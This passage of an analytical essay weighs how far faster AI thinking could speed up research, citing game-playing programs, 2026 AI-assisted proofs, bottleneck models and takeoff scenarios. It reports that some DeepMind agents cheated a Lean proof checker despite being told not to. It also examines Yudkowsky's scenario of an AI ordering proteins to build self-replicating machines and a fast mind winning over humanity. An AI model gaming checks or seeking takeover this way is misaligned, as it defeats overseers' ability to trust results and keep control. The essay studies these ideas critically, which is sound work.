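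Those agents worked quickly but gained much less than the experts from additional time. If one of them and its experiments had run 16 times faster, it could have done 32 hours of its own work in two hours, but that work would still have been worth half as much as 32 hours of an expert's. A speedup gives a system more time without changing how well it uses that time, which was Vinge's point about the dog.

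Later experiments with long runs found a similar flattening. In the AIRA_2 competitions, tripling a single agent's time from 24 to 72 hours moved it past less than a sixth of the human competitors still ahead of it. Tan and colleagues' agents also stalled, but erasing their records helped them improve again, so at least part of the slowdown came from how they used those records rather than a shortage of good ideas.

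The RE-Bench results describe the agents of 2024, and systems have since become much better at long tasks. METR mainly measures this by the *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when a system has a 50% chance of completing it. Ord notes that the time horizon has grown exponentially or even faster, but warns against reading too much into it, because even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

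Faster thinking explains little of this growth, since leading models in ordinary service generate text hardly any faster than they did in early 2024. They improved mainly by making better use of each hour of work.

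## Progress in games and mathematics, where nothing has to be tested in the world

If fast thinking can compress centuries of progress anywhere, it should do so in board games and pure mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work. Vinge's "what if's" are simulations run in the mind, so they need a good model of what is being simulated, and the rules of a board game are a complete model of the game.

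### Go and chess in 2017

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It started with the rules of Go and random moves, and played against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which improved the next round of searching. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

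AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person who takes three hours over a serious game would need almost 1,700 years, without a break, to play that many. AlphaGo Zero was about 200,000 times as fast, mostly because many copies played at once. It spent about 0.4 seconds on a move, so a 200-move game took 80 seconds, 135 times as fast as the person. The remaining factor of 1,500 is the number of games that must have been in progress at any moment.

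The program also learned far less from each game than people do. If a professional reaches full strength after 10,000 games, which is a guess, that takes 30,000 hours of play. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that level in 72 hours, so by this measure it learned about 400 times as fast as a person.

In those three days it rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, then played previously unknown variations more often. Professionals have since adopted an early corner invasion that they used to consider a mistake. But the program was slow to learn ladders, long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

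Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way. According to DeepMind's report of December 2017, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. It discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself, and as it improved it largely stopped playing some of them, such as the French Defence. About 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games, so the four hours amount to more than two years of chip time.

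Both programs depended on a perfect simulator. A computer can work out the exact result of a move almost instantly, and the rules determine who has won. If AlphaGo Zero had played on physical boards, with 1,500 games running at once and each taking three hours, it would have needed more than a year to reach the same total.

### The proofs of 2026

A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof if a person or AI system writes it in Lean, a programming language. Many of the mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 came with a Lean version.

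The largest batch appeared on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI reported that it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most thorough commercial service. The model had little human help, as most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

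One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said the model had invented a completely new code by "some crazy recursive construction", and that nobody could read the paper without AI help. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her messages at length in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Human researchers had been getting closer too, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

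Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026) recounts that three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and that in 2025 two mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which follows from local smoothing. OpenAI had its proof for all dimensions on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. The key idea was a new auxiliary differential equation.

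In the same announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI reported that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This bears on the argument that hard problems become too large for any computer to solve. The hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had relied on, held that each variable added to a basic logic puzzle multiplies the work of solving it by at least some fixed factor. If the work doubles with each variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. If a better algorithm's work doubles only with every ten variables, the same speedup adds about 100. A new idea can therefore achieve what no realistic speedup could, although Yang notes that turning the disproof into practical algorithms will take a lot more research.

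On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is closely related to the determinant. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n-by-n table grows only as a power of n, and the two proofs show that the permanent needs more. Anthropic's lower limit for the permanent grows like e raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 instead (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Both limits are well below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. The two companies probably solved such an old problem within a day of each other because their models had just become good enough, not by luck.

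A day later OpenAI's model proved that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). A model had found a method that fast in October, and the new proof rules out a faster one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the exponent was 2.

The Riemann hypothesis took the most human guidance. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to a summary by 0dev, *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*, the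 run took several days, 60 helper agents and 31 million tokens, or about 62 researcher-days. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 away from the line.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. In one, it set the length of a chain of transformations at the square root of the length of the sum they were studying. His timeline covers 41 days, from an OpenAI result on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16. Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann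 Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), doubts that current AI could have done it alone and describes a collaboration over months. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power they used.

A similar case in cryptography had practical consequences. In July, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack effectively halves the strength of the key, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The researcher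 contributed partly through persistence, and Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) quotes a prompt that rejects "low hanging fruit" and demands "proper research".

### How large a speedup do these results show?

If a model solves a 35-year-old problem with three hours of computing, the ratio of those times, about 100,000 to one, doesn't measure the speedup, because mathematicians don't work on an open problem continuously. They try it when they have a new idea, publish what they can and often leave it alone for years. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, for example, recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) that he spent a couple of years of graduate school on a problem about quantum games and got partial results that he is still proud of. OpenAI's model solved the problem in August.

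The table compares three hours of computing with several guesses at the human effort behind one result, at 2,000 working hours a year.

| Human effort | Human hours | Machine hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years on the calendar | 307,000 | 3 | 100,000 |
| Ten years of one expert's full-time work | 20,000 | 3 | 6,700 |
| One year of one expert's full-time work | 2,000 | 3 | 670 |
| The same year, with the model's failures included | 2,000 | 32 | 62 |

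The last row matters because the model produced results on only 372 of about 4,000 problems. If each failure used as much computing as a success, each published result took about 32 hours, counting the failures. Other projects give less information about their failures. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it announced in August. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (x2ever, 2026) describes a hobby project whose six months of automated research made no progress on the hypothesis.

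People fail too, though, and a fair comparison would include the hours of everyone who tried a problem and gave up, which would raise the human total again. A better test sets the problems and the amount of effort in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes one that gives each new model four attempts at each of a set of open problems, with up to a million tokens per attempt, the equivalent of two researcher-days.

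For work of this kind, a speedup of tens to low thousands of times seems defensible, though little of it comes from serial speed. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result took between one and 20 million tokens, equivalent to 2 to 40 researcher-days. At 50 to 80 tokens a second, one chain of thought produces less than a million tokens in three hours, so the system probably ran several in parallel. If an expert would have taken a year of 250 working days to get the same result, the model needed between a sixth and a 125th as much thinking. The rest of the advantage must come from broader knowledge or better ideas.

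The best evidence for better ideas is how quickly the results improved. In August Claude made no headway on the Riemann hypothesis itself, and by mid-November the proof was finished. Models did not become hundreds of times faster in those three months, but they did improve, Alpöge supplied a plan, and OpenAI's October work gave him a starting point. Breadth also helps. OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

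Running many copies at once can matter much more than it did in October. Leech and colleagues point out that three hours of computing per result is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. At three times human speed, 10,000 agents working around the clock would do about 360 years of one researcher's work in a day. That comes close to the centuries of thinking in a short time that the speed-of-thought argument describes. But if many of the agents follow the same ideas, they will make far less progress than that total suggests.

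### Why quick and certain checking helps

A system with a 9% success rate produces about ten failures for every success, and someone has to tell them apart. In early 2026, AI systems gave confident proofs for all ten problems in a challenge called First Proof, but only two held up when experts examined them, according to The Sociable. If an expert needed a week per manuscript, checking 4,000 attempts would take about 80 years of work. Easy verification removes this bottleneck, so extra copies of the system become useful instead of adding mostly noise.

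Checking by software also makes long arguments possible. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, an argument of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being right. When software checks each step, the system can retry a bad one before building on it. DeepMind used this method for an agent that solved nine open Erdős problems (summarised in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, 2026).

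The Riemann proof would hardly have been usable without machine checking. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A referee reading 100 pages every working day would need ten years to finish it. Independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm the Lean version in a day.

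A checker has to be strict as well as fast, because a system under pressure to succeed will exploit any gaps in the checker. When DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14% of the agents cheated after being told not to, as The Next Web reported. The one task Lean leaves to people is confirming that the formal statement means what they intended. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reviewers compared the formal statement with one that the Lean community had already vetted, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

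Checking a proof is much quicker than understanding it. OpenAI calls its October 26 manuscripts "raw research data" and asked experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Waiting for those groups would limit further progress to human reading speed, but waiting isn't always necessary, because AI systems can evidently build on one another's theorems before people have absorbed them. In the October 6 release, for example, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release.

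In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Games and formal proofs fit that description best. Much of cryptanalysis also fits, since an attacker can try a method on a weakened key and see whether it works. Searches for better geometric arrangements fit too, because a program can score each candidate. A system called AlphaEvolve tried 67 problems, many of this type, and slightly improved the best known answer to 23 of them. One of its users said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have found any one of these results with a few months' work.

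Ordinary programming fits this pattern less well, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. Formal verification rules out such failures where engineers can state exactly what the software must do. In AI research, a computer can score a new training method automatically, but only after running it. In laboratory science, the score has to come from an experiment.

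## Experiments, training runs and other steps that thinking cannot hurry

How long an experiment takes depends mostly on the cells, materials or machines in it, and very little on how fast the experimenter thinks. Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster thinking in the same way as it limits the gain from adding workers. The formula is the same, with the share of a project's time spent thinking in place of the share of the work that can be divided, and the speedup of that thinking in place of the number of workers.

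Suppose thinking takes 90% of a project's time and becomes infinitely fast. The other 10% takes as long as before, so the project goes ten times faster. The table shows the overall speedup for other shares of thinking time.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 58 times as fast | Thinking 10,000 times as fast | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 10.0 | 10 |
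| 99% | 37 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 55 | 909 | 1,000 |

A speedup of 58, roughly that of Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips, brings most of the possible gain in the first two rows. In those rows, thinking ten million times as fast as a person has no practical advantage over thinking 10,000 times as fast. A century of research can fit into a week only if the waiting that must happen in sequence totals less than a week, or about 0.02% of the century.

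The law assumes that faster thinking doesn't change the amount of waiting. Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over whether a fast or very able thinker could reduce that waiting.

### "Thinkism" and the returns to intelligence

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading all the literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data has to come from new experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which don't grow any faster.

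Kelly accepts that a very capable AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He rejects only the idea that discoveries would follow within minutes or days. He calls thinking "maybe even a small part" of science but gives no figure, and the table shows how much depends on it. His examples come from fields with slow experiments, so they are weak evidence about mathematics or software. His argument does not fully support his reassurance that nobody alive needs to worry, since even a tenfold speedup would fit 50 years of research into five.

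Dario Amodei has tried to sort out which fields would gain most. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", after the economists' term for the gain from one more unit of labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he lists five things that would hold it back:

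- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better thinker could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and reluctance to change habits.
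- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects all but the last of these limits to loosen over time. An AI might develop a way to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals, or help design a better system of clinical trials. He therefore rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that it would add very little.

His main evidence comes from biology, where he worked before he moved into AI. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and it is often a tool, such as genome sequencing. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many began as small projects that hardly anyone thought promising. Most don't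 depend on one another, so different teams could work on them at the same time. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

CRISPR supports Amodei's view of discovery and Kelly's view of what comes afterwards. A better thinker might have saved much of the 25 years before researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. But regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023, and developing that treatment and trying it on patients took up much of those eleven years. Amodei's list of discoveries is also biased, because people can see in hindsight which ideas were available early but can't list the ideas that still need data.

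Other readers question Amodei's estimate from both directions. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, expects slower progress because human failings, institutions and laws constrain it more than he thinks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks allow no shortcut. Neither offers a way to calculate the effect.

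### A formula for bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models a research project as a large number of tasks, some for people and some for machines. The pace of the project is an average of the output on each task, and the type of average determines how strong the bottlenecks are. An enormous gain on one task raises an ordinary average, but a harmonic average depends mostly on the tasks with the lowest output, much as overall speed in Amdahl's law depends on the slowest steps. The parameter θ (theta), which sets the type of average, is 1 for the ordinary average and −1 for the harmonic one, and lower values mean tighter bottlenecks.

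Suppose that machines, including AI, take up a share s of the research budget and become m times as productive at the tasks they already do. The pace of research then rises by this factor:

increase in pace = (1 − s × (1 − m^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets s at one third. If θ is −1, b is one half. With these values, machines that are 100 times as productive double the pace of research, and infinitely productive machines multiply it by only 2.25. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, making AI infinitely productive at its half raises the pace by 44%.

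Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5 instead of 2.25. The figure is higher because a laboratory that no longer has to pay for machine tasks can spend that third of its budget on the remaining work, which speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. The formula therefore overstates the speedup when the remaining step is a wait that extra money can't shorten. Doubling the budget of a cancer trial, for example, doesn't halve the time it takes to find out whether the tumours come back.

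The result changes completely when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If u is the share of today's human tasks that people still have to do, and the machines are infinitely productive, the limit becomes:

greatest increase in pace = (u × (1 − s))^(−1/b)

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest increase in pace (θ = −1, s = one third) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
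| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |

The range of tasks an AI can do therefore matters more than how fast it does them. If machines do half of all research tasks at the start and then take over half of the human ones, research becomes 6.8 times as fast if they are 100 times as productive, and only 9 times as fast if they are ten million times as productive. Jones defines AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. In his model, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks to do that, however good it is at them. If it takes over 80%, it only has to be about ten times as productive as machines are now.

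The evidence for a θ of −1 is indirect. Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found negative values in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, the study compared teams of people with different abilities, not people working with machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up one narrow task achieves little, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do every task that consists of thinking. Jones expects that such a machine could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics.

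### Would a better thinker need fewer experiments?

Amdahl's and Jones's models take the list of tasks as given. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* disputes this, arguing that a good enough thinker could learn far more from each observation than scientists do.

The story takes place on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a message. After a month and a half, people have received a picture of about four million bits. The stars then stop for ten years while the planet's best minds study it. Another picture follows every ten years, and after a few, people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The senders are slow and not very bright. People learn how the senders' computer networks work, solve their version of the protein folding problem, and mail-order molecules that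 assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders, a speedup of about 60 billion.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

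He acknowledges that data limits what anyone can learn, but thinks the limit is far above human performance. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. With a million equally likely explanations, a researcher who tests one at a time needs about half a million experiments on average. A researcher who always finds a test that splits the remaining explanations in half needs 20. Better thinking could therefore remove almost all of the experiments. But if each of the 20 takes a week and must be chosen using the result of the one before, the project still takes 20 weeks, no matter how fast the researcher thinks.

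The plot also shows why thinking can't replace data entirely. After ten years of work on the first picture, two rival theories remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering, are enough to choose between them, and the third picture forces a major revision of the winner. In the apple example, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A superintelligence might well think of relativity, but it would need a different observation to know it was true.

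How much an AI could gain this way depends on how much unused information existing data contain. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can replace months of laboratory work on a single protein. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had collected over decades. Particle physics is at the other extreme, because its existing measurements fit too many theories. Jones notes that even AlphaFold speeds up only one step in the long process of designing a drug.

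### Ordering proteins by post

A fast mind could also look for the quickest physical route to what it wants. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them, forming a simple machine that can build better machines. During the week's wait, the AI has 19,500 subjective years to look for a better option, such as a faster courier or a new combination of existing technologies, and it tries another route if one is blocked.

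Kelly quotes a version in which the parcel arrives in two days, and rejects it as thinkism. Both versions assume that the designs work the first time, which can be tested now that AI systems can design proteins.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs bind to their targets. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion,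 a specialised design program, had reported a 19% success rate.

The models did much better when they started from a protein that already worked. They rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. In a similar test on fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 versions still bound. Designers seem to depend more on the laboratory when a design is further from known proteins.

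With a success rate of 11%, the simplest version of the scenario would almost certainly fail. If a machine needed ten new proteins and the AI ordered one design for each, the chance that all ten would work is about one in four billion. If the AI ordered 50 designs for each protein instead, the chance of getting at least one working design for every protein would be about 97%, assuming that successes are independent. Someone would have to test the 500 designs to find the ones that worked, so the AI would need a round of laboratory work before it could assemble anything.

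Binding to a target is also a much easier goal than building a machine. The proteins would have to fit together, move in the right way and then build something else, and each step could fail for reasons no one could foresee. This would probably take a longer series of tests, with at least one delivery in each round. The protein results therefore suggest that a week is far too short for a system with present abilities, but they don't show that the route would take decades. More thinking time would help only as far as it improved the designs. The low success rates suggest that the models lack knowledge about proteins, and supplying it might take further experiments.

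### When the experiment is a computation

AI research also has to wait for its experiments, because they run on computers, and a computer doesn't run faster when the mind using it thinks faster. An online thought experiment imagines a person who wakes up as software on special brain-like hardware and thinks a million times faster than before. To this person, a one-gigahertz computer seems to run at one kilohertz. Compiling a simple program takes 30 seconds, which feels like about a year. The screen stays dark, because no graphics chip can draw the 60 million frames a second that smooth motion would require. A very fast internet connection feels like an early dial-up modem.

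Such a mind would do best at work that needs very little computing. If it spent a subjective year on each book, it could write one every 30 seconds. The thought experiment ends with the mind using its writing to win over the human population. It would be poorly suited to AI research, where testing an idea can occupy thousands of chips for days.

Readers of the thought experiment raised two objections. The first is that the mind could use many computers at once and would have plenty of time to devise programs that run well in parallel. The second is that if engineers can build circuits that run a mind a million times faster than a brain, they can presumably use similar circuits for other computations, including experiments. That works only if the fast circuits are flexible. Taalas's chip, for example, can't train or test any model other than the one wired into it, so hardware like this would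 speed up the researcher but not the experiments.

The problem already exists at much lower speeds. For an AI with a speedup of 58, an eight-hour overnight experiment lasts more than 19 subjective days. A human researcher sleeps or does other work while the experiment runs. An AI could work on other projects or design a better experiment, but it eventually needs the result.

Yudkowsky guesses that AI research would go 50 times as fast if its researchers thought 1,000 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, this implies that waiting for computers takes up only about 2% of the original research time, or that the researchers find ways to reduce it to that. If waiting took up 20%, research would go about five times as fast.

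### Can thinking replace computing power?

With extra thought, researchers might choose their experiments better and so need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far AI companies can make this exchange. They combine computing power for experiments, C, with thinking work, L, in a standard economic formula:

research effort = (a × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

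Here a is the weight of computing power, and σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at the same level with equal weight, and thinking work then increases 100-fold while computing power stays fixed. With σ at 2, research effort grows 30-fold. With σ at 0.5, which corresponds to Jones's θ of −1, it only doubles, and even unlimited thinking couldn't do more than that. With σ at 0, it doesn't grow at all, because every unit of thinking needs its own unit of computing power.

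If σ is above 1, AI that improves its own software can set off an intelligence explosion without more chips, provided that λ, which measures how well research divides among many researchers, is greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, so an explosion requires ideas to become *easier* to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

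They estimated σ from 27 data points, each for one company's choices in one year. The companies were OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes.

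Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite results. When they measured the first input as raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When they measured it instead as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

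The results differ because computation got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. In the first version, companies bought more computation as its price fell, which looks like substitution. In the second, they kept paying for full-size experiments as the price rose, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

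Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses raw computing power. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the result, but it changes it completely. The first estimate also falls to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculate the price of computing differently.

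The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones, and some help only at a large scale. But researchers can already predict some properties of a large model from very small ones. If results carried over from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company could run 1,000 of them for the price of one full-size run. This large, one-time gain would raise the ceiling but not remove it. To keep raising it with the same chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

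In Whitfill and Wu's second version, more efficient algorithms don't remove the limit either. An algorithm that needs half the computing power reduces the computing each experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more capable model with the same chips, and the experiments for that model grow in proportion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed and say settling the question will take more data. A company could help by publishing how often its small experiments correctly predicted what worked in its largest models.

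### How long a training run takes

Even with unlimited computing power, some computations take a long time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A model learns through a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, so Trammell counts the depth of training runs among the limits on working in parallel. A mind sped up 58 times would experience a three-month run as more than 14 years of waiting, and one sped up a million times would experience it as 250,000 years. If every major improvement needed a new run of this length, AI couldn't go from human level to far beyond it in days, however fast it thought. The generation time, which is the calendar time that one round of AI improving AI takes, could be no shorter than the run.

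Developers can shorten training runs by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability every four and a half months. At that pace, and with the same chips, a three-month run would shrink to one day after about two and a half years. Automated research could make this happen sooner. But companies have generally used such savings to train better models rather than to finish sooner, and an AI trying to build a successor more capable than itself would also have to choose between a better model and a shorter run.

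Developers can also improve an existing model without starting again. After the main training run, they can repeatedly train it further to make it better at particular kinds of work, which is known as post-training. They can also give it better tools or let it reason for longer. Such changes can take much less time than a full run, and some need no training at all. Post-training is quickest where a computer can check the model's attempts, as in mathematics and programming, and slowest where the model has to wait for laboratory results. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this approach can improve a model.

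## Faster minds building faster minds

People who expect a takeoff faster than the length of today's training runs would allow usually assume that each round of improvement will take less time than the last. A faster AI researcher would finish its successor sooner, and that successor would build the next one in even less time, so a modest speedup could grow into an extreme one.

### Solomonoff's model

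In the speed explosion Yudkowsky described in 1996, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and so on, so the total time approaches four years. Ord uses the same figures to retell an older model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

In the original, computing gets cheaper rather than faster, and the savings pay for more artificial computer scientists. The model has two equations:

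yearly growth of the research community = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1, and x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is the level of spending, scaled so that when R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys AIs equal to the whole human community. With the constant 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years while c stays at 1. Once there are as many AI researchers as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years.

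For any positive R, the research community becomes infinitely large after a finite time. Solomonoff calculated this time as 4.6 years for an R of 1, about 11 years for 0.1 and 21.5 years for 0.01, so cutting the spending by a factor of 100 lengthens the wait less than fivefold. He guessed that R would be 0.1. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers in a single year.

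This model adds researchers without reducing their output to account for duplicated work. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas in far more detail than people can by talking.

Even in the simpler version, the doubling time reaches "minutes" only at the very end. It falls from two years to one minute after 20 doublings, when the AIs think a million times as fast as they did at the start. By then, only two minutes of the four years remain. To continue, the AIs would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips within a minute.

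### Researchers who run on their own chips

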